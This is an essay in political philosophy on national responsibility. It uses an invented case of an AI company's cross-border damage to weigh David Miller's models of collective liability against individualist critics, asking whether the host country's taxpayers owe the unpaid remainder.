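# National responsibility and whether citizens should bear the costs of their state's risky industries

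## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

National responsibility is the idea that the people of a country can share responsibility for what their nation or state does, and can owe something for it, even if most of them took no part. Political philosophers have developed the idea mainly for wrongs that states commit, such as unjust wars. A narrower question concerns private industries that can do great damage across borders, of which artificial intelligence (AI) companies are the main current example. If such a company harms people abroad and cannot pay for all the damage, may its host country make taxpayers cover the rest, including those who opposed the industry or had no say in it?

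Suppose a country with 100 million taxpayers is home to an AI company whose system does 60 billion dollars of damage in other countries. The company and its insurers can pay only 20 billion, which leaves 40 billion, or 400 dollars per taxpayer if everyone pays the same. (These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) The country is the host state, meaning the state on whose territory, and under whose laws, a risky industry operates. The 40 billion is the residual bill, meaning the debt to the victims that remains once the company and its insurers have paid all they can. The case leaves open whether the government supervised the company well and whether the country is a democracy, because theories of what citizens owe differ on how much these things matter.

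### From the company to the taxpayer

Anyone who defends the 400-dollar bill has to defend three claims. The first is that the company's debt becomes a debt of the host state. The second is that the state's citizens, taken together, ought to fund that debt. The third is that this particular citizen ought to pay a certain sum as part of the citizens' joint debt. A good argument for one claim may not support the others, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

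The standard statement of the law on state responsibility is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law. Under its second article, a state commits a wrongful act only when conduct is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A private company's accident does not automatically meet either condition, and the rules on private conduct have further complications. A state might also pay without owing anything, for example to keep the peace with its neighbors, and its taxpayers would still be 400 dollars poorer.

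Now suppose the state does owe the 40 billion. Chinen (2014), in *Complexity Theory and the Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of State Responsibility*, describes two ways the loss reaches citizens: the government raises taxes, or it pays out of funds that would otherwise have bought public services. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, a United Nations commission awarded 52 billion dollars in compensation, and sales of Iraqi oil paid for it. Iraqis were living under a dictatorship at the time of the invasion. Chinen's other case is Paraguay. In 2010 an international court found that the state had failed to give members of an Indigenous community adequate water, food and health care, and held it responsible for 13 deaths. Two years later an arbitration tribunal ordered Paraguay to pay a foreign investor 39 million dollars. Chinen accepts that nobody can show this money would otherwise have gone to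 the community, but the case illustrates who might go without when a state pays a debt abroad. Citizens do end up bearing such costs, but a further argument is needed to show that they should.

The last step, from what citizens owe as a body to what each citizen owes, can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. In *Distributing States' Duties*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins imagines five teenagers who do odd jobs together. One of them carelessly stumbles, and a bookcase slides down the stairs and breaks a child's foot. The group plausibly owes the child something. But if the teenagers voted four to one that the poorest of them should always pay the medical bills, most people would think that was wrong, and the group's debt would not justify it.

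Some theorists work with fewer steps. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, the Oxford political theorist David Miller (2008) assigns the costs of fighting global warming first to states, then lets each state divide its share among its citizens. He does this partly because no agency could enforce a separate target for every person on earth. His more principled reason is that nations should settle such matters for themselves, ideally through democratic debate. This approach may be enough for climate policy, but in the invented case it would leave out the middle question of whether citizens ought to fund the debt at all and address only how they should share it.

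### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several relations. The least demanding is causal responsibility. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Peter Vallentyne gives the example of someone who flicks a light switch, not knowing that a stranger has wired it to a bomb. Her action causes the explosion, but Vallentyne argues that the explosion does not reflect her agency, since she could not reasonably have known what the switch would do.

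Outcome responsibility extends further, to results that others can properly credit or debit to a person's agency whether or not she is to blame. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré coined the term, and Miller developed it. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, gives two examples. A customer in a shop full of breakable goods takes every care and still knocks something over. A gardener lights a bonfire with the usual precautions, and a freak gust carries sparks to the neighbor's shed. Both will normally apologize and pay, though neither deserves blame. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, quotes Miller's own example of a driver who damages one person's car while rushing another person to hospital. The driver may have acted admirably and still owe for the repair.

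The scope of this notion is less clear than the examples suggest. Steinhoff points out that Miller elsewhere ties outcome responsibility to what it is reasonable to expect of normal people, and nobody could reasonably expect the driver to leave the patient by the roadside. On that test the driver would seem to owe nothing. Steinhoff therefore keeps the version in the hospital example and adds a limit familiar from law, that a person who acts justifiably owes compensation only if she infringes someone's rights. Suppose Bill attacks Jane, who knows that he beats his wife whenever a woman gets the better of him. Jane fights him off, and he goes home and beats his wife. Jane foresaw the beating and her self-defense contributed to it, yet she owes Bill's wife no compensation. The limit is relevant to the host state because any part the state played in causing the 60 billion dollars of damage also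 involved someone else's conduct.

People are morally responsible for what they did when they are open to praise or blame for it. Zellentin lists the usual conditions for blaming someone for a harm: she could and should have known of the danger, she could have acted otherwise, and her action caused the harm. A gardener who lights a bonfire beside a shed in a gale and burns the shed down meets all three.

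Remedial responsibility is a duty to put a bad situation right, whoever caused it. Collins gives the example of a team of mountaineers, one of whom has hurt himself and needs help to get down. If the injury is serious, perhaps the strongest climber should go with him, in case he needs carrying. If it is minor, his closest friend in the team may be the natural choice. If a teammate caused the injury, perhaps she should go. Miller's list of the links that can give someone this duty includes moral and causal responsibility, having benefited, having the capacity to help, and belonging to the same community, according to *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, Akhtar's (2009) review of Miller's book of the same name. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes Miller's admission that "there is no algorithm" for ranking the links and that people must fall back on intuition.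 Two people could therefore agree on every fact of the invented case and still disagree about who should pay.

Outcome responsibility is one common basis for a remedial duty, but it is not sufficient. On Zellentin's account, the victim must also have suffered a wrongful loss. Even a permissible act can cause such a loss if it infringes the victim's rights. A baker who loses customers to a better baker, however, has no claim against the rival, even though the rival is outcome responsible for the loss.

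### Liability without blame

Anyone who demands that taxpayers pay is claiming that they are liable, meaning that they have a duty to bear part of the cost of repair. Liability does not imply blame. People commonly pay for damage that others caused, as when parents pay for a window their child broke, and paying does not make them guilty of it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held, in a line that Blomberg quotes, that there can be "no such thing as vicarious guilt".

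Collins and Lawford-Smith's *Responsibility for States' Actions* draws a similar line between culpability and obligation, and shows that each can occur without the other. Someone who did nothing wrong may have to fix a problem because only she can, and a culprit who cannot repair the damage may have no obligation to repair it. So a citizen who campaigned against the AI company for years is not exempt from the 400-dollar bill just because she is blameless. But the government needs a positive reason to take her money, so it cannot justify the bill just by assuring her that nobody is accusing her of anything.

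Miller also distinguishes identifying responsibility from assigning it. Identifying responsibility means finding out who meets the conditions for it, and the finding can be correct or incorrect. Assigning responsibility means deciding to attach a cost to someone, and that decision can only be justified or unjustified. Steinhoff gives an example: if someone will kill you unless you point to a tomato and call it a horse, you have every reason to call it a horse, but it is still a tomato. Similarly, a tax office might have sound administrative reasons for charging everyone 400 dollars, but those reasons would not make everyone responsible for the damage.

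### Nation, state, government and citizenry

In everyday speech, "the country" can refer to the nation, the state, the government and the citizenry at once. A nation, in Miller's definition as Brooks cites it, is a body of people with a common identity, including shared values and an attachment to a territory, who aspire to govern themselves politically, whether or not they succeed. The Kurds, for example, are a nation without a state of their own. A state is a lasting set of institutions (legislature, courts, ministries, public service) with authority over a territory. A government is the group of people who currently run those institutions, and the state still owes its debts after they lose office. The citizenry is all of the state's citizens.

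Taxpayers are another, slightly different group. Resident foreigners pay tax but usually cannot vote in national elections, while small children are citizens but pay no income tax. Collins avoids part of the difficulty by counting anyone subject to a state's authority as a member of it, but an argument based on voting will not apply to all those people.

Collins and Lawford-Smith show that whether citizens are responsible for what their state does can depend on what we take the state to be. If it is the citizens taken together, and they act as one, its acts are in some sense theirs. If it is the executive, legislature, judiciary and public service, ordinary citizens are not part of it, and holding them responsible for its acts requires a separate argument.

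### Groups that can act

Saying that a state "owes" money presupposes that states can have duties. Many philosophers think they can, because they regard a state as a group agent, meaning a body that has decision procedures and can form and revise intentions. A company is a group agent, unlike the people waiting at a bus stop, because its board can adopt a plan and drop it after learning it was a mistake, and the plan need not match what any one director privately wanted. According to Collins, states qualify because they have clear membership rules, have ways of deciding that are distinct from those of their members, and authorize particular people to carry out the decisions.

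It is harder to say whether the citizenry is a group agent. Collins and Lawford-Smith test this idea against a demanding account by Philip Pettit and David Schweikard, on which members must act jointly to set common goals, form the judgments that guide the group, and settle who acts for it. Voters arguably do none of this, since they leave it all to the politicians they elect. But one could also say that delegating these tasks is a way of doing them, since politicians must still face petitions, protests and the next election. Anyone who wants to pass a debt from the state to "the people" as a single body has to take a position on whether the people are an agent, or find an argument that does not need them to be one.

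International law treats the state as one legal person. Under the first article of the International Law Commission's text, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. The official commentary treats the state "as a unity", with officials as the people through whom it acts. This helps an injured country because it faces a single debtor, which cannot plead its own domestic law as an excuse and does not disappear when its government falls. But the arrangement settles only whom the injured country may bill, not who inside the debtor state should fund the payment.

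Chinen doubts that anyone can fill this gap completely. Chinen draws on complexity theory to treat the state as emerging from countless interactions among people and institutions, in a way that can't be traced directly back to individual contributions. On this view, any rule for passing the state's debts down to citizens will be somewhat incomplete and arbitrary. Even if this is true, some rules are still better than others. Charging everyone a flat 400 dollars is somewhat arbitrary, but charging only people whose surnames begin with M is plainly worse.

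The philosopher Peter French used a plane crash to examine how a company can be at fault when its members are not, or are only slightly. On November 28, 1979, an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. Airline staff had changed the coordinates in the flight computer only hours before departure. Nobody told the crew, who had been briefed on a route over flat sea ice well to one side of the mountain, and the pilots could not make out the slope ahead in the white glare. A commission of inquiry under the judge Peter Mahon attributed the disaster chiefly to the airline's poor procedures, which had made the mistake possible. Failing to pass on a correction is a common office mistake, and the employees' individual lapses add up to far less fault than 257 deaths seem to call for. The rest of the fault lay in how the company organized its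 work, which it could have organized differently.

The example is open to dispute. The chief inspector of air accidents had earlier attributed the crash to the captain's decision to keep flying low when the crew was unsure of its position. Defenders of individualism, the view that a person can be responsible only for her own acts and contributions, may also reply that particular managers ran a bad system and should be held individually responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* records that philosophers still disagree about whether groups can be morally responsible independently of their members. Even if they can, Erebus shows only that the airline was at fault, not that its baggage handlers owed the families anything. A citizen of the host state may feel about as far removed from the AI company's system as a baggage handler was from the flight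 computer.

### If taxpayers do not pay

The citizen's complaint has force, but if citizens don't pay the 40 billion dollars, someone else must bear the cost. As Miller remarks about climate change, such costs "have to fall somewhere". In everyday accidents, Zellentin sees only two candidates, the person who caused the damage and the person who suffered it, and thinks it fairer as a default that the causer should pay. In the invented case, the causer has already paid everything it can, so the remaining choice is mostly between other people who did not cause the damage and the victims, who did not cause it either.

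Sometimes the victims' own governments, foreign donors or property insurers help pay. Usually, though, the victims bear whatever nobody else pays, and the burden on each of them is far heavier than it would be on each taxpayer. If the damage were spread evenly over two million victims, each would lose 20,000 dollars after the company's money ran out, while covering the same loss would cost each taxpayer in the host state 400 dollars. This difference is a strong reason to spread the loss, but a weaker reason to spread it over these taxpayers in particular, since everyone in the world could share it for a few dollars each.

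A rule making the host country's taxpayers liable for harm caused by its risky industries might still be worth having, because it would protect victims without anyone having to prove fault. Zellentin cautions that usefulness can justify such a rule only for future cases, because it is unfair to hold people to a convenient rule that did not exist when they acted. A host state that had adopted the rule before the accident could cite it when billing its taxpayers. Without the rule, the state would have to show its citizens some other connection between them and the harm, and until it did, the victims would bear the 40 billion.

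## David Miller's case for national responsibility

Miller proposes membership of a nation as that connection. He set out the argument in the article "Holding Nations Responsible" (2004) and expanded it in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), a book mainly about what people in rich countries owe to people in poor ones. The book's main examples of shared responsibility are a riot, a racist society and a polluting firm controlled by its workers. The argument would therefore need some adapting to justify charging taxpayers for an AI company's accident.

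According to Akhtar, Miller's book begins from two reactions to a picture of a starving person. We see a victim, but we also wonder what she might have done to avoid this, and which political and economic institutions caused it. Miller wants a theory of global justice that makes room for both reactions. He holds that people everywhere have a claim to protection of their basic human rights, but he doesn't think justice demands the equality between countries that many people want within a country. His theory therefore permits some of the gap between rich and poor countries, and he needs to explain why.

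### Keeping the gains and answering for the harms

Miller's case relies on the idea of outcome responsibility. In a passage that Steinhoff quotes, he writes that it often gives us reason to "let gains and losses stay where they fall". A nation that grew rich through sensible choices may therefore keep most of what it earned. But if a nation is responsible for the good results of its choices, it is also responsible when those choices hurt outsiders, and it then owes those outsiders something.

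In the climate lectures, Miller illustrates the point with the example of a team. Someone who works hard in a team that produces something good is partly responsible for the result and deserves a share of it. If the team damages the common environment, she shares responsibility for that too, and others can justifiably require her to help pay compensation. He applies the same reasoning across generations. People born in a developed country enjoy conditions that past practices and institutions created. Miller argues that if they claim those benefits as members of the nation, they must also accept the costs that came with them, including damage to third parties.

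This is a good reply to a citizen who wants to share in her country's benefits but not its costs. It has less force against someone who also gives up her claim to the benefits, for instance because she thinks no country is entitled to its wealth and the world should share it. The symmetry also leaves open which group has to answer for a given harm. In the AI case, shareholders have the clearest claim to the company's profits, so by the symmetry, they should bear the costs before taxpayers do. To show that taxpayers are responsible, Miller needs to explain how groups come to be responsible and who counts as a member.

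Laid out in order, the whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents are outcome responsible for the gains and losses they produce, whether or not they deserve praise or blame.
2. Some groups are outcome responsible as groups, either because their members sustain a common outlook or because they take part in a fair joint practice.
3. When such a group is responsible, its members share the responsibility, including those who did little and those who disagreed.
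4. Nations are groups of this sort.
5. A nation answers for what its state does on its behalf.
6. Those who are outcome responsible for a loss that others wrongly suffer normally have to help repair it.

If all of this is right, the members of a nation owe a share of the cost of the harm it does abroad. Miller uses two models to support the claims about groups.

### The mob and the American South

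Under Miller's like-minded group model, people who share aims and a common outlook also share responsibility for what some of them do. His example, in the passages Steinhoff quotes, is a mob rampaging through a neighborhood. Some rioters attack people, destroy property and loot shops, others shout abuse or make threats, and others only run alongside, urging on the violent ones and adding to the excitement and fear. Miller holds the whole mob responsible for the damage, and each participant for an equal share of it. His reasons are that every rioter contributed to an activity that was certain to hurt people, whether or not she intended the particular damage, and that it may be impossible to work out how much each rioter caused.

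Suppose 50 rioters do 100,000 dollars of damage. On Miller's view, each starts out owing 2,000 dollars. Those who only ran and cheered may later persuade the looters to take on more, but Miller thinks the rioters must settle that among themselves, and it doesn't change what they owe the residents. The equal split is a starting point for people who all took part, and it places the burden of uncertainty on them rather than on the residents. Steinhoff objects that not knowing the shares does not make them equal. This is true, but the residents still need someone to pay.

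The second example covers a much larger group, white people in the American South after the Civil War. Feinberg had discussed how some of them committed racist violence against Black people. Most took no part but generally sympathized with the violence, because they shared a culture of racial inequality. Miller concludes that they shared responsibility for it too, because by taking part in the community they helped sustain the climate of opinion in which it happened. He says this holds even for those who voiced opposition to the violence.

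A rioter who runs with the mob encourages the man with the brick by shouting. In a line Akhtar quotes, Miller says that people in such groups take account of "the support they are receiving" from the rest when they act. A white shopkeeper in Georgia, by contrast, may never have met anyone who took part in a lynching. If he sympathized with lynching and his neighbors knew it, one can still see how his attitude helped the killers, who could expect nobody to stop them or testify against them. But it is much harder to see what support he gave if he spoke out against lynching.

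Several critics stop agreeing with Miller at about this point. In a passage that Steinhoff quotes, Pierik (2008), in *Collective Responsibility and National Responsibility*, agrees that all Southern whites were responsible for the subjugation of Black people, but denies that those who disapproved of lynchings were as responsible for them as those who carried them out. This seems right, and it suggests a limit on the model. A shared outlook may implicate people in what it directly supports, such as segregation, which needed nearly everyone's cooperation, without implicating them equally in every crime committed under its influence.

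Pierik also gives a counterexample, which *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (Dzah, 2017) retells. Students march against a cut in student loans. They agree that the cut is unjust, and they want a peaceful march because a riot would discredit them. On the way they pass an apartment building with a poster calling students parasites, and a few marchers lose their tempers and stone the building. It would be unjust to charge all the students for the damage, because they were like-minded about their cause but not about throwing stones. Miller's own test gives the same result, since he holds people responsible for the consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and the peaceful marchers had no reason to expect the poster or the stones. The model therefore requires people to share a general aim and also to share, or at least knowingly encourage, the way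 some of them pursue it.

### The firm and the river

David Miller's cooperative practice model holds that those who benefit from a fair joint practice and can influence it must share its external costs, even if they have no common outlook. His example is a firm controlled by its employees, whose manufacturing process puts chemicals into a river. A cleaner technology exists but costs more. The employees discuss whether to switch, and the majority prefers to keep the existing process. Miller argues that if the firm has to pay for cleaning up the river, all the members should bear the cost, including those who voted for the cleaner technology.

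The case for making a reluctant taxpayer pay depends heavily on Miller's verdict that the firm's dissenters are liable for their share of the damage. In the text that Steinhoff reproduces, Miller reasons that the dissenters benefit from the practice through their income and the other advantages of the job, that the firm treats them fairly, and that they have a fair chance to influence its decisions. He does not say that anyone may blame or punish them.

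Suppose the firm has 100 members, 60 of whom vote for the dirty process, and the clean-up costs 1 million dollars. If everyone pays, each member owes 10,000 dollars. If the 40 dissenters are exempt, each of the other 60 owes about 16,700 dollars. The majority could fairly complain about this, because the dirty process was cheaper and the savings went into everyone's pay, including the dissenters'. An exemption would also make a "no" vote very attractive, since a member could vote against the dirty process, hope to lose, collect the higher pay and owe nothing for the river.

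Miller argues that democratic procedures depend on people who lose a vote regarding themselves as bound by the result. Just as a member of the minority must comply with a decision she strongly dislikes, she must bear her share of the costs if the decision turns out to be costly. Voicing opposition is not enough to excuse her, because the vote gave her a chance to object, she accepted a procedure in which she might lose, and she still receives the benefits. Doing nothing does not excuse her either, because Miller thinks that a member who stands by still gets her share of the benefits or, in a like-minded group, gives the others passive support.

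Miller makes an exception when the result is so morally offensive, or so far outside the authority of the body that made the decision, that civil disobedience or something like it would be justified. The minority is then not bound. If the river firm's majority voted to poison a rival's wells, or to have all the members' children work in the factory, a dissenter would owe neither obedience nor money. Ordinary pollution presumably falls well short of this, as would most decisions about how strictly to regulate an industry. Miller's wording requires only that disobedience would be justified, not that the dissenter actually disobey. His reasons for charging the minority also imply other excuses, since they would not apply to a member whom the firm cheated of her wages or kept out of the meeting.

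The weakest step in the argument is from a duty to comply with a decision to a duty to pay for its consequences. Losing a vote may oblige me to go along with the decision, because a group can't function if members ignore its rules whenever they disagree. It does not obviously follow that I have agreed to compensate outsiders for any harm that results. The dissenters' share of the savings partly justifies charging them. But suppose the dirty process raised each member's pay by only 500 dollars in total. The dissenters could then give back everything they gained from it and still owe 9,500 dollars each, and only the democratic argument would be left to justify that remainder. Miller does not cap a member's share of the costs at the amount she gained.

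### Why nations and not only states

Both models describe groups in general, and Miller thinks nations fit both. According to Akhtar, his reason is that members of a nation feel they belong together because of what they have in common, including a public culture (a set of understandings about how to live together and on what political terms). Miller draws on both models in a sentence Brooks quotes, when he says that we share responsibility for what our nation does because we identify with our compatriots, hold the same values, and receive the benefits that a national community provides.

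Dzah reports three reasons Miller gives for attributing responsibility to nations and not only to states, though it might seem simpler to speak only of states, which have treasuries to pay from. First, when a state harms its own citizens or others, treating it as acting on behalf of a nation makes it easier to explain why the nation's members share the responsibility. Second, some nations have no state, and a nation fighting to secede may do great harm. Third, a state may cease to exist while the nation it acted for survives and may still have wrongs to answer for.

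In the climate lectures, Miller also asks what connects taxpayers to the actions of their state, since they end up paying its debts. He finds this question especially pressing when the state is not a democracy. Because states change, he also asks whether today's German state should answer for the pollution from heavy industry in communist East Germany, and if so on what grounds. He thinks a nation lasts longer than a regime because its members identify with their forebears and still live with the practices and institutions they inherited from them.

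In the same discussion, Miller considers a proposal much closer to the AI case, that a state is responsible for whatever happens within its borders. On this view, a state that allows a factory to release sulfur dioxide is responsible for the pollution even though it had no direct part in causing it. Miller questions the proposal on the grounds just given, that regimes fall, borders move, and the people who bear the cost may never have controlled the state. These objections apply mostly to old pollution and undemocratic states. A democracy that taxes its citizens for last year's accident has much the same borders and voters as it had when it let the company operate. So a defender of the 400-dollar bill may not need the nation to connect the past with the present.

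### Do nations fit the models?

Many of Miller's critics think he should do without the like-minded model. Pierik concludes that it is not a plausible account of collective responsibility, and that the cooperative practice model is a good one but of little help with nations. Jacob Levy, writing in the same journal in 2008, does not discuss the cooperative practice model by name, but Steinhoff reads both Levy and Pierik as holding that it suits states better than nations. The river firm has members, meetings and votes, and a state has these or something like them. A nation can make decisions only through its state or some other organization that speaks for it.

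Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's Models and Their Applicability to Nations*, rejects both models for nations and thinks giving up national responsibility would be an improvement. Ulaş examines three of the settings where Miller uses the like-minded model, from the smallest group to the largest, and argues that the model works less well as the group grows. In a large group, it does not adequately describe all the members, and whatever they agree on is too abstract and vague to have the causal force the model needs. For example, 100 million people may all value freedom or be proud of their country's inventors, but beliefs this general are compatible with strict regulation of AI and with none, so they can hardly explain why a company released a dangerous system.

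Ulaş also argues that Miller's analogy between a nation and an employee-led business fails in various ways. Some differences are clear even from Miller's short description of the firm. A worker applied for her job and can look for another, while most people are born into their nation and can leave only if another country admits them. The workers discussed and voted on the process that polluted the river, whereas voters in a national election choose between parties with positions on hundreds of subjects and may never vote on the one that later costs them money. The workers' extra pay also came from the polluting process, but the advantages of belonging to a nation, such as a common language and a sense of home, would exist without the risky industry.

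Together, these differences weaken the reasons that made it fair to charge the firm's outvoted members, though none is decisive alone. A worker in a town with one employer cannot easily leave either, and in some countries a single industry is so important that it decides elections. Some of the differences also count against states, which have a decision procedure and a budget that nations lack, but still don't give citizens a vote on each decision or an easy way to leave.

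Miller has replied at least in part to the question of whether nations are organized enough. Dzah cites a 2012 remark in which Miller alludes to Pettit's idea of "embryonic group agents", roughly groups that are not yet full agents but could develop into them. Dzah doubts that this helps with the marching students, and it is hard to see how it could, since calling a crowd an embryonic agent does not make the peaceful marchers part of a decision to throw stones. The idea is more promising for a nation that already has a democratic state, but in that case it is mostly the state that acts.

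In the invented case, the choice between nation and state affects who gets a bill. If the debt comes from belonging to the nation, a foreign engineer who lives and pays tax in the host country owes nothing on that ground, while a citizen who emigrated years ago and still feels attached to home might owe 400 dollars. An ordinary tax would charge the engineer instead of the emigrant. In a state with several nations, such as the United Kingdom, someone would also have to decide whether an AI company in London is the responsibility of the English or of the British. Dzah drops the distinction and speaks of nation-states, treating cases where nation and state do not coincide as exceptions. This simplification is sensible for a tax bill, but it gives up the shared identity on which Miller wanted to base the argument.

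### Six ways to be connected to the victims

Even if the critics are right that neither model fits nations, citizens might still have to pay, because Miller thinks outcome responsibility is only one of six links that can give someone a remedial responsibility. He includes so many because he starts from the victims. He finds it "morally intolerable", in words Brooks quotes, to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so we must hold somebody responsible for relieving it, and the links help us decide whom. In the AI case, different links identify different parties.

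| Link | Whom it picks out in the AI case |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The company whose system did the damage |
| Moral responsibility | The company's managers, if they were careless, and perhaps officials who ignored warnings |
| Outcome responsibility | The company, and the host nation too if one of Miller's models fits it |
| Benefit | Shareholders, staff and customers, many of them abroad, and the host country in so far as it gained |
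| Capacity | Any country rich enough to help |
| Community | The victims' own compatriots |

The company is the most obvious candidate to pay, but it has already paid all it can. Ability to pay doesn't distinguish the host country from other rich countries, and ties of community give the victims' own governments a stronger reason to pay. Having benefited could make the host country's taxpayers liable only up to the amount they gained, and the same applies to customers in other countries. So only outcome responsibility could give the host country's taxpayers a special duty to cover the whole remaining bill, and it does so only if they are collectively responsible for what happened.

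Dzah would give capacity priority over the other links. Dzah argues that when a country cannot repair a historical injustice it committed, the duty passes to a group of other countries that can. By analogy, if the host country were small and poor and the company enormous, richer countries would have to step in. This would help the victims, but it would not justify charging the host country's taxpayers in particular.

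All six links are also limited in what they can support. Brooks quotes Miller as saying that remedial responsibility depends on its being morally unacceptable to leave people in a "deprived or needy condition". A family that loses its savings when the AI system wrecks a bank's records may well be in that condition. A foreign investment fund that loses 2 percent of its value is not, although it may still have a claim to compensation from whoever is outcome responsible for the loss. If a large part of the 40 billion is losses like the fund's, the links based on benefit, capacity and community will not cover that part, and the argument again depends on whether the citizens are responsible as a group.

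### The AI company and the two models

The like-minded model would apply only if citizens of the host country shared an outlook that encouraged the company to do what it did. In such a country, crowds might cheer every new release, newspapers might mock anyone who mentions safety, and voters might throw out the one minister who proposed inspections. The company's managers could then say with some truth that they took the risk because the public wanted it. But the students' march suggests a reply even in this case. The public may want cures and cheap services from AI without wanting anyone to skip the tests, and a company that skips them acts on its own account. The model barely applies in a country where people disagree about AI. It would also treat the campaigner against the company harshly, since Miller did not excuse Southern whites who spoke out.

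The cooperative practice model looks more promising at first because an outvoted citizen seems to resemble an outvoted worker, but an outvoted shareholder is the closer match. The workers in Miller's example own and run the business that pollutes the river. They choose the process, can change it at the next meeting, and keep the money it saves. Taxpayers do not own the AI company. They have no vote on how it trains its systems, what it tests or when it releases them, and its profits go to the shareholders. The shareholders who control the company are therefore the people most like Miller's workers. If a private owner held the firm in the example and the townspeople merely lived nearby, few people would think that the town had to pay for the river because the firm was located there.

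The model avoids this difficulty if the practice that citizens share is the country's economic and legal system, which lets AI companies operate on certain terms. Miller argues similarly about greenhouse gases. Critics had pointed out that the emitters were private people and companies, many of which no longer exist. He answers that a citizen who emitted nothing in the past still belongs to a nation that played a part in the emissions, and benefits from the practices and institutions that allowed them. He rejects historic responsibility as the main basis for sharing the costs of climate change, partly because early emissions may have done little damage by themselves, but he still holds that private pollution can leave a nation with a debt.

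Miller also says in the lectures that a polluter who could not have foreseen the damage must normally still repair it, with possible exceptions if the causal connection is very indirect or if the process brought large benefits to the wider community. Both exceptions could matter for AI, because the connection between a citizen's vote and a faulty AI system is very indirect, and AI companies will say that their products benefit everyone. The rule in the lectures is stricter than the test in his book, which covered only what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Under the book's test, citizens would owe nothing for an accident that nobody could have expected.

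On this restatement, citizens have together permitted a risk on certain terms, which is different from running the company. Suppose the host country's parliament debated a law requiring AI companies to carry enough insurance to pay 50 billion dollars for damage abroad, and rejected it by 55 percent to 45 because insurance was expensive and the country wanted the investment. That decision is quite like the river firm's vote for the cheaper process. The company and its insurers could pay only 20 billion of the 60 billion dollars of damage, but would have paid 50 billion under the law. Rejecting it therefore accounts for 30 billion dollars of the residual bill, or 300 of each taxpayer's 400 dollars.

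For those 300 dollars, citizens who supported the law and lost are in nearly the same position as the outvoted workers, provided that they gained from the investment and had a fair chance to influence the result. Both conditions need evidence from the particular country. The remaining 100 dollars would have been missing even if these citizens had won. To charge them for that part, a defender of Miller's model would have to find another decision they shared in, such as the decision to allow the industry at all.

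## The objection that only individuals can be responsible

The claim to those 300 dollars depends on the premise that a group's decision can make a member liable even if she voted against it. Individualists deny this. If they are right, a citizen who voted for compulsory insurance and lost owes the foreign victims nothing, however fair the vote was and however much investment the country gained.

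*Collective Responsibility* (Lewis, 1948), a classic statement of individualism, appeared while people were still arguing about German war guilt. H. D. Lewis considered it one of the most certain principles in ethics that nobody can be morally responsible for what someone else does. He called the contrary belief a "barbarous notion" and said he would rather give up moral accountability altogether than return to it. His main reason is that if people literally share responsibility, praise and blame fall on everyone alike, and nobody's conduct is morally better than anybody else's. This argument works against the theologians he had in mind, such as Reinhold Niebuhr, who taught that all human beings are implicated in sin, but it works less well against Miller, who spreads responsibility only within a particular group and only for particular harms.

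Lewis's example of a burglary is more persuasive. A hardened thief and a reluctant novice break into a house that an acquaintance with a grudge against the owner told them about. Someone else covers their escape, and a receiver sells the goods. Lewis writes that "It is not one crime that we have but many", and that each of the five is guilty in proportion to his own part rather than sharing responsibility for the burglary. The acquaintance may be the worst of them, even if the law never punishes him. Similarly, when a poor woman steals a loaf for her starving children, Lewis holds that "society" does not share the guilt of her theft. Other people may be to blame for the separate wrong of leaving her in need, but each only for what he or she could have done about it.

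In the AI case, this method would produce a list of individual acts, such as an inspector ignoring a bad test result, a minister blocking the insurance law, and a voter choosing a party that had promised less regulation. Each would be responsible for her own part, and the voter's part is so small that it is hard to see how such parts could add up to 40 billion dollars.

Yet Lewis is less hostile to the 400-dollar bill than his opening suggests. He accepts that a teacher who can't find the culprit may have to punish the whole class, and that an aggressor nation may have to pay reparations to give its victims some redress. He knows that reparations fall on people who did nothing, most obviously infants and the unborn. John Locke had hoped to avoid this by allowing the death penalty for those who fought an unjust war but leaving their property to their families. Lewis answers that a family may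 suffer more from losing a father than from losing his property. He distinguishes bearing the consequences of another person's act from being morally accountable for it. His principle therefore permits the tax, though he regards such measures as expedients that are always partly unjust.

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson (2002) argues in *Collective responsibility* that any claim about a group's duties has to translate into requirements on particular people. If a crime belonged to a group and did not break down into what individuals did, nobody could justly divide the blame or the punishment among them. On this view, "the host country owes 40 billion dollars" means that particular people each owe some amount, and somebody has to justify each person's share.

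The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) traces scepticism about group responsibility to two claims found in Max Weber and Lewis: that groups cannot form intentions, and that they cannot be blameworthy. D. E. Cooper argued in 1968 that a collective can be responsible in a way that does not reduce to the responsibility of its members, which Downie disputes in *Collective Responsibility*. But even if Cooper is right, that is not enough to answer Narveson, because a group's responsibility does not by itself make any member responsible. The airline's fault in the Erebus crash, for example, did not make its baggage handlers liable.

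However, costs are easier to pass on than blame. When a court orders a company to pay damages, its shares fall, and someone who bought them last week loses money despite doing nothing wrong. Her choice to buy the shares helps justify her loss, and a defender of the tax has to find something in the citizen's position that helps justify the tax in the same way.

### The twins, the taxi and the Sunday club

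Steinhoff goes further than Lewis by denying that innocent members are liable even for compensation. He thinks Miller's two models fail for groups of any size, so whether nations fit them hardly matters. He argues mostly through counterexamples, which vary in quality.

Steinhoff objects to Miller's step from "we cannot tell who did how much" to "our starting point must be that the group is collectively responsible". He imagines that one of two identical twins has committed a murder and nobody can find out which. He calls anyone who is either the murderer or the murderer's twin "twin-disjunctively responsible". Both men meet this definition, so Steinhoff says that, by Miller's reasoning about the mob, we should start by treating both as liable to punishment.

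Miller can fairly reply that every rioter joined the riot, while one of the twins did nothing. The example also concerns punishment, and uncertainty about who caused the harm may do less to justify prison than to justify a repair bill. In 1948 the Supreme Court of California held two hunters liable for an injury when both had carelessly fired toward a companion and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. Unlike the innocent twin, both hunters had done something wrong. Steinhoff himself allows that ignorance can sometimes justify an authority in assigning equal shares.

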